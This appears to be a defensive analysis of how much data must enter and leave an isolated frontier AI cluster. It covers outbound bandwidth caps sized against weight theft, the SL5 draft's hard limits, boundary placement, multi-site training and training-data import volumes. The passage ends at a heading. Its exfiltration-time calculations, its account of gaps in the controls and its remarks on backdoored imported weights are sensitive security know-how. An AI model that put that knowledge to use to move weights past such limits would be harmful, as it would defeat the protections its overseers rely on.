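# What data must enter and leave an isolated frontier AI cluster: volumes, directions and urgency

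## Why does it matter how much data crosses the edge of an isolated AI cluster?

An isolated AI cluster is a group of computers that trains and runs AI models without an ordinary connection to any outside network. Developers consider building one mainly to protect the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights are stored in files, and a thief who copies them can run the model. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting datacenters and model weights, that the thief can then remove the safety training the developer added before release.

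A cluster that exchanged nothing with the outside would be safe from theft over a network, but close to useless for research. Researchers have to bring in datasets, code and container images (file systems that package a program with everything it needs to run). They also need to take out charts of a training run's progress, test scores, samples of what a model writes and some of the telemetry, the automatic measurements of temperature, errors and speed that engineers use to keep the machines working. Research agents, which are AI models that run experiments by writing code and using tools, add traffic in both directions, including transcripts, the full records of a model's inputs, outputs and tool use on a task. All of this crosses the boundary, the controlled edge of the cluster. The weights should stay inside, and so should every checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training,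 often with the optimizer's working data.

Inbound data can carry malicious code or poisoned training examples, so larger inbound volumes require more inspection and cause more delay. Any outbound capacity that researchers get might also let a thief send out stolen model weights. A data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction, could block all outbound data, but then no results would reach anyone outside.

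How strict the boundary has to be depends on the attacker. RAND, an American policy research organisation, set out a scale of five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. In Thiergart's summary, Security Level 1 (SL1) protects against amateurs, SL3 protects against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 protects a priority target of a state's cyber operations. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads, has since drafted a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It describes an attacker ahead of the public state of the art, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard is mainly meant for a lab that has nearly automated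 its own AI research.

### Large weights, small results

Against an opponent like that, a defender has to assume that some attack will get through. The size of the weights then helps the defender. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the weights of a frontier model at hundreds of gigabytes or more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its own weights as "multi-terabyte". A researcher may need to see far less data in a day: a few curves, a table of scores and some pages of model output. A page of English takes roughly 3 kilobytes, so 2 terabytes would hold more than 600 million pages.

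An outbound limit exploits this difference. It is a cap, ideally one that hardware sets, on how many bytes per second may leave the cluster. The time a thief needs follows from one division:

**time to leave = weight size ÷ outbound rate**

An assumed model with 2 trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. For the weights to take a year to leave, outbound data must be limited to about 5.5 gigabytes a day, an average of 0.5 megabits per second, which is far below the speed of an ordinary home connection. If 100 days is long enough, the limit rises to 20 gigabytes a day. At 1 gigabit per second, a modest speed for a single server, the weights could leave in under four and a half hours.

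The table converts between the usual units, using 8 bits to a byte, a billion bytes to a gigabyte, and about 4 bytes of English to a token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes.

| Outbound rate | Data per day | As text, tokens per day | Time for 2 TB to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 1.08 GB | 270 million | 5 years |
| 0.5 Mbit/s | 5.4 GB | 1.35 billion | 1 year |
| 1.85 Mbit/s | 20 GB | 5 billion | 100 days |
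| 10 Mbit/s | 108 GB | 27 billion | 18.5 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.08 TB | 270 billion | 44 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 10.8 TB | 2.7 trillion | 4.4 hours |

The formula uses an average rate, but researchers also care how long each file takes to arrive. At a steady 0.5 megabits per second, a 1-gigabyte file takes over four hours to leave the cluster. If the boundary let the same daily allowance pass in bursts, the file could leave in seconds, while the weights would still take a year. How soon a result is needed therefore matters separately from its size.

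The time a theft takes also depends on the size of the model and how much of the channel the thief controls. At a rate that would make 2 terabytes of weights take a year to steal, 200 gigabytes would take about 36 days. A thief who will accept a compressed and slightly worse copy saves time in proportion. Legitimate traffic already occupies part of the channel, however, and a thief who controls only a tenth of it needs ten times as long. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early statement of the upload-limit idea, argues that this helps protect servers that answer customers. Even if a limit low enough to stop theft outright is impractical, the attacker still has to control a substantial fraction of the upload bandwidth, which may be a serious obstacle. A cautious designer would still set the limit as though the thief had the entire channel.

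The argument applies to little besides weights. Thiergart noted that algorithmic secrets, the methods a lab uses to improve its models, can be just a couple of lines of code. No usable data limit would stop them from getting out. According to a separate RAND report on protecting these secrets, they can also leak through conversations or a visible screen.

Model outputs are also worth stealing, because a rival can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real gain in the copying model's abilities. If each transcript were 100,000 tokens long (an assumption), 10,000 of them would total 4 gigabytes. The limit that would stretch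 the theft of the weights over a year would still let that much data out in a single day.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

At least one frontier developer already limits outbound traffic for this reason. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a tier on the company's own scale, which is separate from RAND's. The tier came with more than 100 security controls, most of them familiar from other security-conscious organisations. Anthropic singled out "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (egress means outbound traffic) as more specific to protecting model weights.

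Anthropic described these controls as working largely through detection. Moving something as large as a model uses an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic expected to eventually set limits low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal a model before being detected. It also said that putting the controls in place had been a "forcing function" for understanding and governing how data flowed out of its internal systems. If Anthropic needed that push, it presumably had no complete inventory of its outbound flows beforehand, and it has not published one since.

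The later documents add little on this point. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress controls first among ten notable measures, without the word "preliminary", and credited them with making the theft of weights "more time-consuming and detectable", but gave no rate. The August report keeps bandwidth limits among its ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bandwidth limits have known gaps. In both reports, Anthropic says its protections are not meant to stop state attackers with novel attack methods, and in August it added that no frontier developer currently meets that bar.

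Full isolation goes further, and Anthropic's view of it changed during 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of past commitments, describes a February plan for a "mock secure research environment", a very small simulation of the company's key workflows with isolated networks and "green lines" for limited remote connections. The simulation was meant partly to show how much this arrangement would reduce productivity. In May Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built a prototype, was running workloads in test environments to measure the effect on productivity, and planned to deploy inference systems (the ones that run finished models) in isolated environments "in the near future".

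Those tests are probably the closest any lab is publicly known to have come to finding out what an isolated cluster must exchange with the outside world. Anthropic has not published how much the tests reduced productivity or any data volumes from them.

### The SL5 draft's hard cap

The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, goes further than detection. It calls for a physical limit, enforced by hardware, on the bandwidth leaving each Weight Enclave, so that the weights stay in "even if attempts go undetected". A Weight Enclave is the inner zone of a larger isolated network, and it holds the protected weights and the systems that use them directly. The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The bandwidth limit falls under control SC-7(10), which covers preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised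 removal of data.

How much data may leave each day depends on whether the defender expects to notice a theft. If it trusts its monitoring, stealing the weights only has to take longer than noticing and stopping the theft. If that takes a day or two, a ten-day minimum leaves a comfortable margin, and for 2 terabytes of weights it allows 200 gigabytes a day. If the defender assumes that nobody will notice, the theft has to take so long that the weights lose most of their value before it finishes. A year is a reasonable guess for that, given how fast models improve, and it lowers the allowance to 5.5 gigabytes a day. Researchers could then take out less than a thirtieth as much data.

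SC-7(10) rests on an assumption that its drafters state openly: protected models must be "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where that fails, the organisation needs other controls. The comparison only makes sense over some period, since a small daily output adds up to any size eventually. Put as a formula, a workable limit exists if

**required output per day × days the weights must take to leave < weight size**

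To protect 2 terabytes of weights for a year by this method, a lab's required output has to stay below 5.5 gigabytes a day. If the lab needs to send out 50 gigabytes a day, the method can protect the weights for at most 40 days. Determining whether real research flows fit within such limits requires measurements that the draft does not supply. The draft recommends calibrating limits to the model's size and the organisation's threat model, so that theft becomes infeasible "within acceptable time scales". It leaves both the time scale and the rate to each organisation, and does not specify how often to test for exfiltration.

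Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the outflow. An organisation can place data-hungry systems inside the enclave so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. It can summarise results before sending them, or strip out a model's "thinking" tokens, the intermediate reasoning that precedes an answer. It can also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and have less capable models outside the enclave carry it out. Transfers too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, so the formula applies only to the network connection.

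The draft is not binding. Version 0.1 dates from March 2026, and no later version appears to be public. *Prevent Exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force's web copy of the control, has the same guidance and also gives no number. The draft has at least reached people who write official standards, since NIST (2026) put a talk about it on the agenda of a workshop on AI datacenter security. Its acknowledgements name security chiefs and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a caution that being named does not imply endorsement. So people who could know the real data flows contributed to a document that leaves the threshold blank. It may be blank simply because labs differ. An attacker could also use a published limit to work out how long a theft would take, and Anthropic says it redacted parts of its roadmap partly to avoid informing attackers about its protections.

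### The reference cluster

There is little public evidence on what data crosses the edge of a frontier lab's systems. No lab appears to have published an inventory of its data flows, let alone one for an isolated cluster. Estimates therefore have to combine scattered figures (the size of a dataset, the length of a transcript, how often a machine reports its temperature) with calculations for an example.

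The example, called the reference cluster from here on, is an assumption throughout and describes no actual lab:

| Assumed quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Accelerators (specialised AI chips) | 100,000 |
| Human researchers | 1,000 |
| Training runs and experiments in progress at once | 1,000 |
| Research agents | 10,000 |
| Main model | 2 trillion parameters, 2 TB at one byte each |

Its model is at the low end of Anthropic's "multi-terabyte". At two bytes per parameter, the same model would fill 4 terabytes, and every outbound allowance in this section would double. Telemetry is proportional to the number of accelerators, and transcript volume to the number of agents, so a reader who thinks a lab runs 50,000 agents can multiply the transcript estimate by five. Under the one-year limit, splitting the daily allowance equally among the 1,000 researchers would give each 5.5 megabytes, or about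 1.4 million tokens of text, and leave nothing for the agents or the machines.

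## Where can the boundary be drawn, and what does each choice force across it?

A researcher needs a share of the outbound allowance only if their screen is outside the boundary. Suppose, for example, that accelerators compute the numbers for a chart of a training run's progress, a logging server in the same building stores them, and a researcher views them in an office across town. If the boundary encloses only the machines that hold the weights, the numbers cross it on the way to the logging server. If it encloses the whole building, they cross it on the way to the office. If it also encloses the office, they never cross it, so no outbound limit applies to them.

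Estimating what must cross the boundary requires specifying where it is. It could go around the weights alone, around the training site with the researchers outside, or around the whole research organisation, offices included.

### Where data enters and leaves an ordinary AI data center

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's July 2026 draft of SP 800-239, divides the computing environment of an AI data center into four zones that can be used to draw these boundaries. It adapts an earlier NIST scheme for scientific supercomputers. The public comment period on the draft closed in September.

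The computing zone contains the accelerators and the fast networks between them. The data storage zone holds datasets, models and checkpoints. The management zone runs the job schedulers, the monitoring and the security logs. It also receives hardware telemetry (temperature, power draw and fan speed), which a small service processor on each machine's motherboard sends over a separate network. The access zone connects the other three zones to the outside.

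Data normally enters and leaves through the access zone. Users and administrators log in there through interactive shells and web portals. An AI gateway receives requests to the models and returns the answers. A data transfer node moves bulk data in both directions between outside storage and the storage zone. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security data centers could limit the data rate at these gateways, which would add an inbound limit to the outbound one.

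During training, the accelerators constantly exchange gradients, the corrections computed for each weight. This exchange is some of the heaviest traffic, but as long as a run stays in one building, it remains inside the computing zone and crosses none of the three boundaries.

### What each boundary encloses

A boundary around the weights encloses the accelerators that use them and the storage for the weights and their checkpoints. The job scheduler, the logging servers and most of the datasets can stay outside, even in the same building. This leaves the least equipment to defend but requires the most data to cross the boundary. Even temperature readings have to leave the cluster before an operator in the building can see them.

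A boundary around the site roughly follows the access zone. Telemetry and stored logs stay inside, but everything the researchers send or look at still crosses. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary here in a proposal for checking compliance with AI treaties. The proposal would put a recording device on every link between the data center and the outside world, including links to the company's own network hubs elsewhere. The paper takes 100 gigabits per second as typical for a single link at a data center's edge. At that speed, 2 terabytes of weights could leave in under three minutes. To stretch the theft over a year, the rate would have to be about 200,000 times lower. An isolated cluster therefore cannot simply keep an ordinary data center's connections and add a filter. Research may not need links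 that fast, since the paper is mainly concerned with traffic to customers.

The main reason to enclose the offices as well is to protect methods. A lab can keep its weights on central servers, but its algorithmic insights are spread over code, documents and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels of protection for them. At the top level, the most protected insights stay in environments with no outside network connection, and people may work on or discuss them only at approved secure locations. The measures also include travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and an end to remote work. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think complete isolation of insights is extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible.

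Enclosing the offices keeps researchers' code and charts inside the boundary, but reading a new paper online, emailing a colleague at a university or asking a supplier about a faulty chip now moves data across it. AI coding assistants that run on someone else's servers would also send data across it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule these out one level below the top. They also divide the organisation into compartments, with strict rules for moving information between them, so two teams in the same building may have a further boundary between them.

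A lab can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, because it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. Such a lab could draw its boundary around the weights or the site and leave the offices online.

### The SL5 draft's two zones

Thiergart and colleagues combine two of these boundaries. Their outer zone, the SL5 Network, covers model development, training and internal use. It is air-gapped, meaning that no network connects it to the outside. The zone can include several data centers and remote offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Researchers work inside the zone, in rooms without wireless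 devices, cameras, microphones or video calls. The zone also contains Weight Enclaves, each with its own boundary.

A dataset from the internet would pass through the layout like this:

1. It arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.
2. Automated tools screen it for poisoned training examples, malicious code and text written to manipulate a model. They quarantine whatever looks suspicious, and people review all of the quarantined data or a sample of it.
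3. Data that passes enters the SL5 Network, where researchers can examine and prepare it.
4. If a protected model is to train on it, the data crosses a second edge, into a Weight Enclave.

Screening is the weak point. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available tools are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and ask for more research on detection.

Researchers can write and try out programs in the outer zone without a full human review, as long as experimental code runs in confined environments. A program that will touch protected weights must first pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature, which the accelerators in the enclave check before they run it. The draft bans interactive coding inside enclaves, so researchers cannot test code line by line in a live session with access to the weights. Instead, they send the code in, and the results leave later,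 subject to the outbound limit.

Four kinds of work need direct access to the weights and so take place in the enclaves: training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations). Interpretability would be hard from outside because it uses activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads each token. A model with 100 layers and 16,000 activations per layer, at 2 bytes each (all assumed figures), would generate 3.2 megabytes of activations per token. An export allowance of 5.5 gigabytes a day would then cover the activations for only about 1,700 tokens, a little over two pages of text. If the interpretability tools run inside the enclave, only the findings have to leave.

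The two edges therefore carry quite different traffic. At the inner edge, datasets, signed code and prompts go in, and metrics, evaluation results and model answers come out, all day. Experiments that AI models carry out run in the outer zone, so a protected model's instructions also have to cross the inner edge, and the results have to come back. At the outer edge, most of the traffic is new data and outside software coming in. Since the draft forbids network connections there, anything that has to leave, such as a fault report for a chip supplier, presumably travels on physical media.

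Researchers who work inside the air gap are still subject to the outbound limit, because it applies at the inner edge and their charts and test scores come from an enclave.

### Why research is harder to isolate than a finished model

A data center that only runs finished models has a much simpler boundary. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities to protect trained models at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses data diodes, and relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component does only what its specification allows. RAND believes such facilities could be built today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses.

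One-way links can separate the outbound flow from the inbound flow, so that each path carries one known type of data in a known format. They cannot remove the outbound flow, because the answers have to reach users. Once the weights and software are in place, the designers know that only prompts should enter and only answers should leave. They can build a checker for exactly that traffic and put a lot of effort into proving it correct, because it will stay in service for a long time.

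Research breaks these conditions every day. The reference cluster has 1,000 runs in progress at once, and many of them exist because someone changed the code. A new training method may need a new library, a dataset in an unfamiliar format or a measurement that nobody logged before. Each of these changes what has to cross the boundary, and a proof about one version of a program does not cover later versions. The amount of software is also a problem. Nevo says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the codebases of leading labs can run to billions of lines.

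Nevo, a co-author of RAND's original report on securing weights, proposed that the US government start with small pilot facilities that support inference but not pretraining, the long first phase of training. Anthropic's announced plan for isolated environments also concerns inference. The SL5 draft aims to accommodate research by keeping most changes in the outer zone and letting only signed code into the enclaves. This slows research, because every idea that involves the protected weights has to wait for testing and a signature.

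### Training across several sites

Gradients stay inside the computing zone only if the whole run fits in one place. Some companies already spread training across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects data centers with dedicated fiber to train a model across them in close to real time. They warn that attackers can target such connections and intercept the traffic.

In conventional training, all the accelerators synchronise after every step. DiLoCo, a method for training over slower links, lets each site train its own copy of the model for H steps before synchronising with the others. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) explain in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this cuts total traffic by a factor of H. In the team's newer version, developed at Google, the sites exchange fragments of the model while they continue to train, and a central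 synchroniser does not wait for sites that fall behind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, with 236 times less bandwidth than conventional synchronisation.

Synchronising less often does not make each exchange smaller. For the reference cluster's model, one update contains 2 trillion values. At 2 bytes each,

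**2 trillion values × 2 bytes = 4 terabytes**

must leave each site, and another 4 terabytes must come back. The update is twice the size of the stored weights because the calculation uses 2 bytes per value instead of one. Coarser rounding shrinks it:

| Bits per value | One update, one way | At 100 Gbit/s | At 0.5 Mbit/s (the one-year limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 TB | 5.3 minutes | 2 years |
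| 5 | 1.25 TB | 100 seconds | 231 days |
| 4 | 1 TB | 80 seconds | 185 days |
| 1 | 250 GB | 20 seconds | 46 days |

It is unclear how much rounding a frontier model would tolerate. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites exchanging updates with a central hub over long-distance fiber. Using 5 bits per value raised the final error by about 0.4% on a tiny model of 22,000 parameters, trained to completion. For a 70-million-parameter language model, 1 bit per value was enough early in training, but Reddy did not measure what a language model needs late in training. Even 1 bit per value would be far too much for the one-year limit, because a single update would take a month and a half to leave.

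Even when compressed, the traffic between sites could expose the model's weights. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the synchroniser collects pieces of the model from each site, so anyone who recorded a full round and could decrypt it would have the weights. Other versions send only changes to the weights, but a channel that can carry a model-sized update in a reasonable time can carry the model just as fast. The SL5 draft's assumption that required outputs are much smaller than the weights therefore fails here, whatever rate the lab chooses.

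Thiergart and colleagues respond by confining each Weight Enclave to a single facility and forbidding direct network links between enclaves, so updates of this size would have to travel on encrypted physical media. They give one speculative example, in which several sites run reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and couriers carry the gradients between them once a day. They also concede that these rules may make training across distant sites infeasible.

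Four terabytes fit on a single solid-state drive, so a courier could easily carry an update, but the delay is more of a problem. If we assume a training step takes 10 seconds, each site completes 8,640 steps in a day. Reddy's simulated sites synchronised after 8 or 50 steps, so the results are little evidence of whether copies of a model that had diverged over thousands of steps could still be merged well. With a central hub, the drives also have to make two trips, one to deliver the updates and another to bring back the combined result.

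The boundary can instead enclose all the sites and the fiber between them. Synchronisation then becomes internal, and its safety depends on the encryption and physical protection of the link. The SL5 draft allows this for traffic in the outer zone but not between enclaves. One of the draft's main open questions is whether anyone can secure a long-distance link well enough against a state attacker. Estimates for the reference cluster therefore assume a single training site.

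### Flows by placement

The table treats each boundary separately. In the SL5 layout, the first column corresponds to the inner edge and the last column to the outer edge, except that the draft does not allow network synchronisation between enclaves. "Outside" means that both ends of a flow lie beyond the boundary.

| Flow | Around the weights | Around the training site | Around the whole organisation |
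|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from external sources | inbound | inbound | inbound |
| Outside software and container images | inbound | inbound | inbound |
| Researchers' own code and settings | inbound | inbound | internal |
| Researchers' remote screens | two-way | two-way | internal |
| Training metrics and logs for researchers | outbound | outbound | internal |
| Evaluation results and sample outputs | outbound | outbound | internal |
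| Hardware telemetry for operators on site | outbound | internal | internal |
| Traffic between a protected model and experiments it runs elsewhere on site | two-way | internal | internal |
| Gradients between accelerators at one site | internal | internal | internal |
| Checkpoints | internal | internal | internal |
| Raw activations for interpretability | internal | internal | internal |
| Synchronisation between training sites | two-way | two-way | internal |
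| Fault reports to hardware suppliers | outbound | outbound | outbound |
| Researchers' email and web searches | outside | outside | two-way |

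## How much training data must enter, and how often?

Datasets from outside have to cross the boundary wherever a lab draws it, and they probably account for more traffic than anything else entering or leaving an isolated cluster. The outbound limit does not apply to them, so the lab can make the inbound link as fast as it likes. Inspecting the data is likely to take longer than moving it.

### Text

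The labs most likely to build an isolated cluster rarely publish how much text they train on, but developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, not far from the reference cluster's 2 trillion, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that it was trained on 33 trillion tokens. *GLM-5* (2026) reports 28.5 trillion tokens for a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) report lower totals.

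| Report | Training tokens | Size at 4 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* (Pro model) | 33 trillion | 132 TB |
| *GLM-5* | 28.5 trillion | 114 TB |
| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | 17 trillion | 68 TB |
| *Motif 3* | 12.5 trillion | 50 TB |
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | 8.2 trillion | 33 TB |

The figure for Motif 3 is too low because its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) can merge several words into one token. Its developers estimate that the same training text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the tokenizers they compared. That would be at least 60 terabytes.

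For the reference cluster, assume a corpus of 30 trillion tokens:

**30 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 120 terabytes**

Bringing in the training data takes a steady 370 megabits per second over 30 days, or 11 gigabits per second over one day. Both rates are well below the 100 gigabits per second that an ordinary data center link can carry.

Training can start before the whole corpus arrives. DeepSeek's largest batches for V4-Pro held 94.4 million tokens, or about 380 megabytes. Assuming each batch takes 10 seconds to process, the run would use about 300 megabits per second and last 40 days, so a link running at 370 megabits per second would deliver data faster than the run uses it. The first shipment would have to include some data from every source, since developers mix their sources throughout training.

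Some training data can enter long after the run has started. A.X K2's training run had stages of 6.4 trillion, 1.4 trillion, 0.22 trillion and 0.14 trillion tokens, and the last stage's data takes up less than 0.6 terabytes. Arcee's data mix also shifted over the run toward higher-quality text, code, mathematics and science. A lab could therefore select and check its final-stage data while the main run is under way.

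### Raw pages, extracted text and tokens

The same web page has very different sizes at different points in its preparation. Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes a new copy of part of the web every month, is a convenient place to see this. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) list the file sizes in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*. The release has 2.14 billion pages, which take up 396 terabytes uncompressed. Compressed, the raw pages come to 93 terabytes. The text extracted from them, also compressed, is only 6.4 terabytes. (Common Crawl gives its sizes in tebibytes, which are about 10% larger than terabytes.)

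Developers then filter the text for quality and remove duplicates, which shrinks it further. DeepSeek, for instance, removes pages that websites generate automatically from templates.

The last step, tokenizing, replaces each piece of text with a number. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) allows 4 bytes for each number. At that size, the 5.93 trillion tokens used in the main pretraining stage of Olmo 7B, an open model, take up 23.7 terabytes. A token of English text is also about 4 bytes long, so tokenizing saves no space by itself. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens needs only 17 bits per token, and packing the numbers that tightly would cut 120 terabytes to 64.

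Importing text is still better. Ordinary compression also shrinks it considerably, and screening tools and human reviewers can read it. A lab that later changes its tokenizer can reuse the text, whereas it would first have to convert old token numbers back to text.

### Images, audio, video and scans

Token counts are a poor guide to the volume of image data a lab must import. *More Than Seeing* (2026) reports training small models on 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. The models processed each image as a series of patches, each counted as one token, but a lab has to import the image file itself. If an image makes up 1,000 tokens and its file is 200 kilobytes (both assumptions), each image token requires 200 bytes of imported data, 50 times as much as a text token. At the experiment's ratio of images to text, a corpus with 30 trillion text tokens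 would include 9 billion images, or 1.8 petabytes (1,800 terabytes). This estimate is rough because it applies a ratio from a small experiment to a corpus 120 times larger.

Video is larger still. Ten million hours at an assumed 1 gigabyte an hour, which is modest quality, would total 10 petabytes. Importing that much would take about 31 gigabits per second over 30 days, or about 2.5 gigabits per second over a year. The same number of hours of audio, at an assumed 64 kilobits per second, would total about 290 terabytes.

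Licensed books and papers often start as scans. Ten million 300-page books would take up 300 terabytes as scans, at 100 kilobytes per page, but 9 terabytes as plain text, at the usual 3 kilobytes per page. These figures are also assumed, but the ratio of about 30 to 1 gives a lab good reason to extract the text before importing it.

### Human feedback and records of product use

After pretraining, developers train a model further on example answers and on people's judgements of its answers. This takes far less data than pretraining. The post-training data for SmolLM3, a small open model, comes to 37.5 billion tokens, or 150 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token.

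Human feedback can require more data to leave the cluster than to enter it. Suppose people compare 100,000 pairs of answers a day, and each answer is 5,000 tokens long. Their scores and comments might total 0.1 gigabytes a day, but the answers total 4 gigabytes. If the raters work outside the boundary, those answers have to leave first and would use almost three quarters of the 5.5 gigabytes a day that the one-year limit allows. Importing prompts and answers that experts have written in advance avoids this export, because nobody has to see the model's own output.

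Records of product use could be the largest continuous source of new text. If a popular AI product handled a billion conversations a day, averaging 2,000 tokens each, it would generate 8 terabytes daily, enough to equal the whole 120-terabyte corpus every 15 days. A lab has little reason to import all of it. A 1% sample is 80 gigabytes a day, which needs only 7.4 megabits per second. These records need especially careful checking because anyone with an account can write anything into them.

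Reinforcement learning also needs task environments, but labs usually package these as software, so their size belongs with code and container images.

### The first load and the refreshes

Most of the data has to enter only once. The table assumes that scans, images, audio and video grow by 2% a month after that. The text refresh is the extracted text of one monthly web crawl, plus some new code.

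| Type of data | First load | Rate over 30 days | Refresh per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code, 30 trillion tokens | 120 TB | 370 Mbit/s | 7 TB |
| Scanned books, 10 million | 300 TB | 930 Mbit/s | 6 TB |
| Images, 9 billion | 1.8 PB | 5.6 Gbit/s | 36 TB |
| Audio, 10 million hours | 290 TB | 890 Mbit/s | 6 TB |
| Video, 10 million hours | 10 PB | 31 Gbit/s | 200 TB |
| Post-training examples and feedback | 0.2 TB | 0.6 Mbit/s | under 0.01 TB |
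| Product records, 1% sample (first load: one year) | 29 TB | 90 Mbit/s | 2.4 TB |
| **Total** | **12.5 PB** | **39 Gbit/s** | **about 260 TB** |

Video makes up 80% of the first load, and text about 1%. Without video, the first load would need under 8 gigabits per second. The refreshes would need about 0.8 gigabits per second with video and 0.2 without it.

The figures for text refreshes are the firmest. Common Crawl's monthly releases have stayed about the same size through 2026, with 2.16 billion pages in October. Much of each release covers pages already crawled, and only 0.7 billion of the addresses in August's release were new. If the new pages are about as long as the old ones, their text would take up a little over 2 terabytes. For code, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists a dataset of 173 billion tokens of new material from GitHub, or about 0.7 terabytes. The GLM-5 team increased its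 unique code tokens by 28% by using newer snapshots of code-hosting sites and a larger collection of web pages containing code.

Developers seem to tolerate data that is several months old. The GitHub dataset in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a June 2026 report, stops at the end of September 2025. Motif 3's newest data dates from March 2026, five months before its report. Neither developer would have needed monthly deliveries for pretraining.

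### What shrinks the flow

Training token counts overstate how much data a lab has to import, because developers often use the same text several times. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists how often each source appears in training. Its nine code sources add up to 1.32 trillion tokens, but the developers use each one two or three times, for a total of 3.37 trillion. At 4 bytes per token, 5.3 terabytes of code would have to enter the cluster instead of 13.5.

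Compression helps most with text and raw web pages. Video files are already heavily compressed, but a lab can convert them to a lower resolution before import if its models do not use the detail. Cutting the data rate to a tenth would reduce 10 petabytes of video to 1 petabyte.

**Synthetic data.** A lab can also use AI models to write training text inside the cluster. For Arcee's largest model, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, or about 32 terabytes at 4 bytes per token. About 6.5 trillion of these tokens came from rewriting web documents, for example as questions and answers, about 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and about 800 billion were code. A lab that generated such text inside the cluster would only have to import the original documents, most of which it would probably want anyway.

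Rewriting cannot add last month's events or a programming library that nobody inside has seen, and the model doing the rewriting may copy errors or hidden attacks from the source documents. DeepSeek filters out automatically generated web pages partly to avoid model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models train on other models' output. This is consistent with Arcee's approach, which starts from documents chosen for quality, but it suggests that a lab cannot replace its imports with unlimited synthetic text.

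Synthetic data also has to stay where it is made. If a protected model generates 32 terabytes of data inside a Weight Enclave and the next model trains there, none of it crosses the boundary. The full dataset is 16 times the size of the weights, so under the one-year limit it would take 16 years to leave. Researchers outside would have to work from samples.

**Starting from an existing model.** *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes updating Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, through continual learning, further training designed to add skills without erasing old ones. The project took three months, including a three-week final training run, and collected expert-written data on subjects that the existing training data covered thinly. At 2 bytes per parameter, the starting model would be about 0.8 terabytes, far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

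A frontier lab would probably rather start from its own model, which is already inside the cluster, but the same approach would let it add new knowledge without another bulk load. Importing someone else's weights could bring in a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a certain input triggers) that a tool for screening text could not find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no control over the data used to train the open model.

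At an assumed 30 terabytes per drive, the text corpus fits on four drives and the video on 334. Because of the SL5 draft's air gap, even a lab with a very fast internet link would presumably carry data from staging to the internal network on drives. The drives should then stay inside or be destroyed there, because a returned 30-terabyte drive has room for 15 copies of the reference cluster's weights and bypasses the outbound limit.

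### Filter outside, or keep the raw data?

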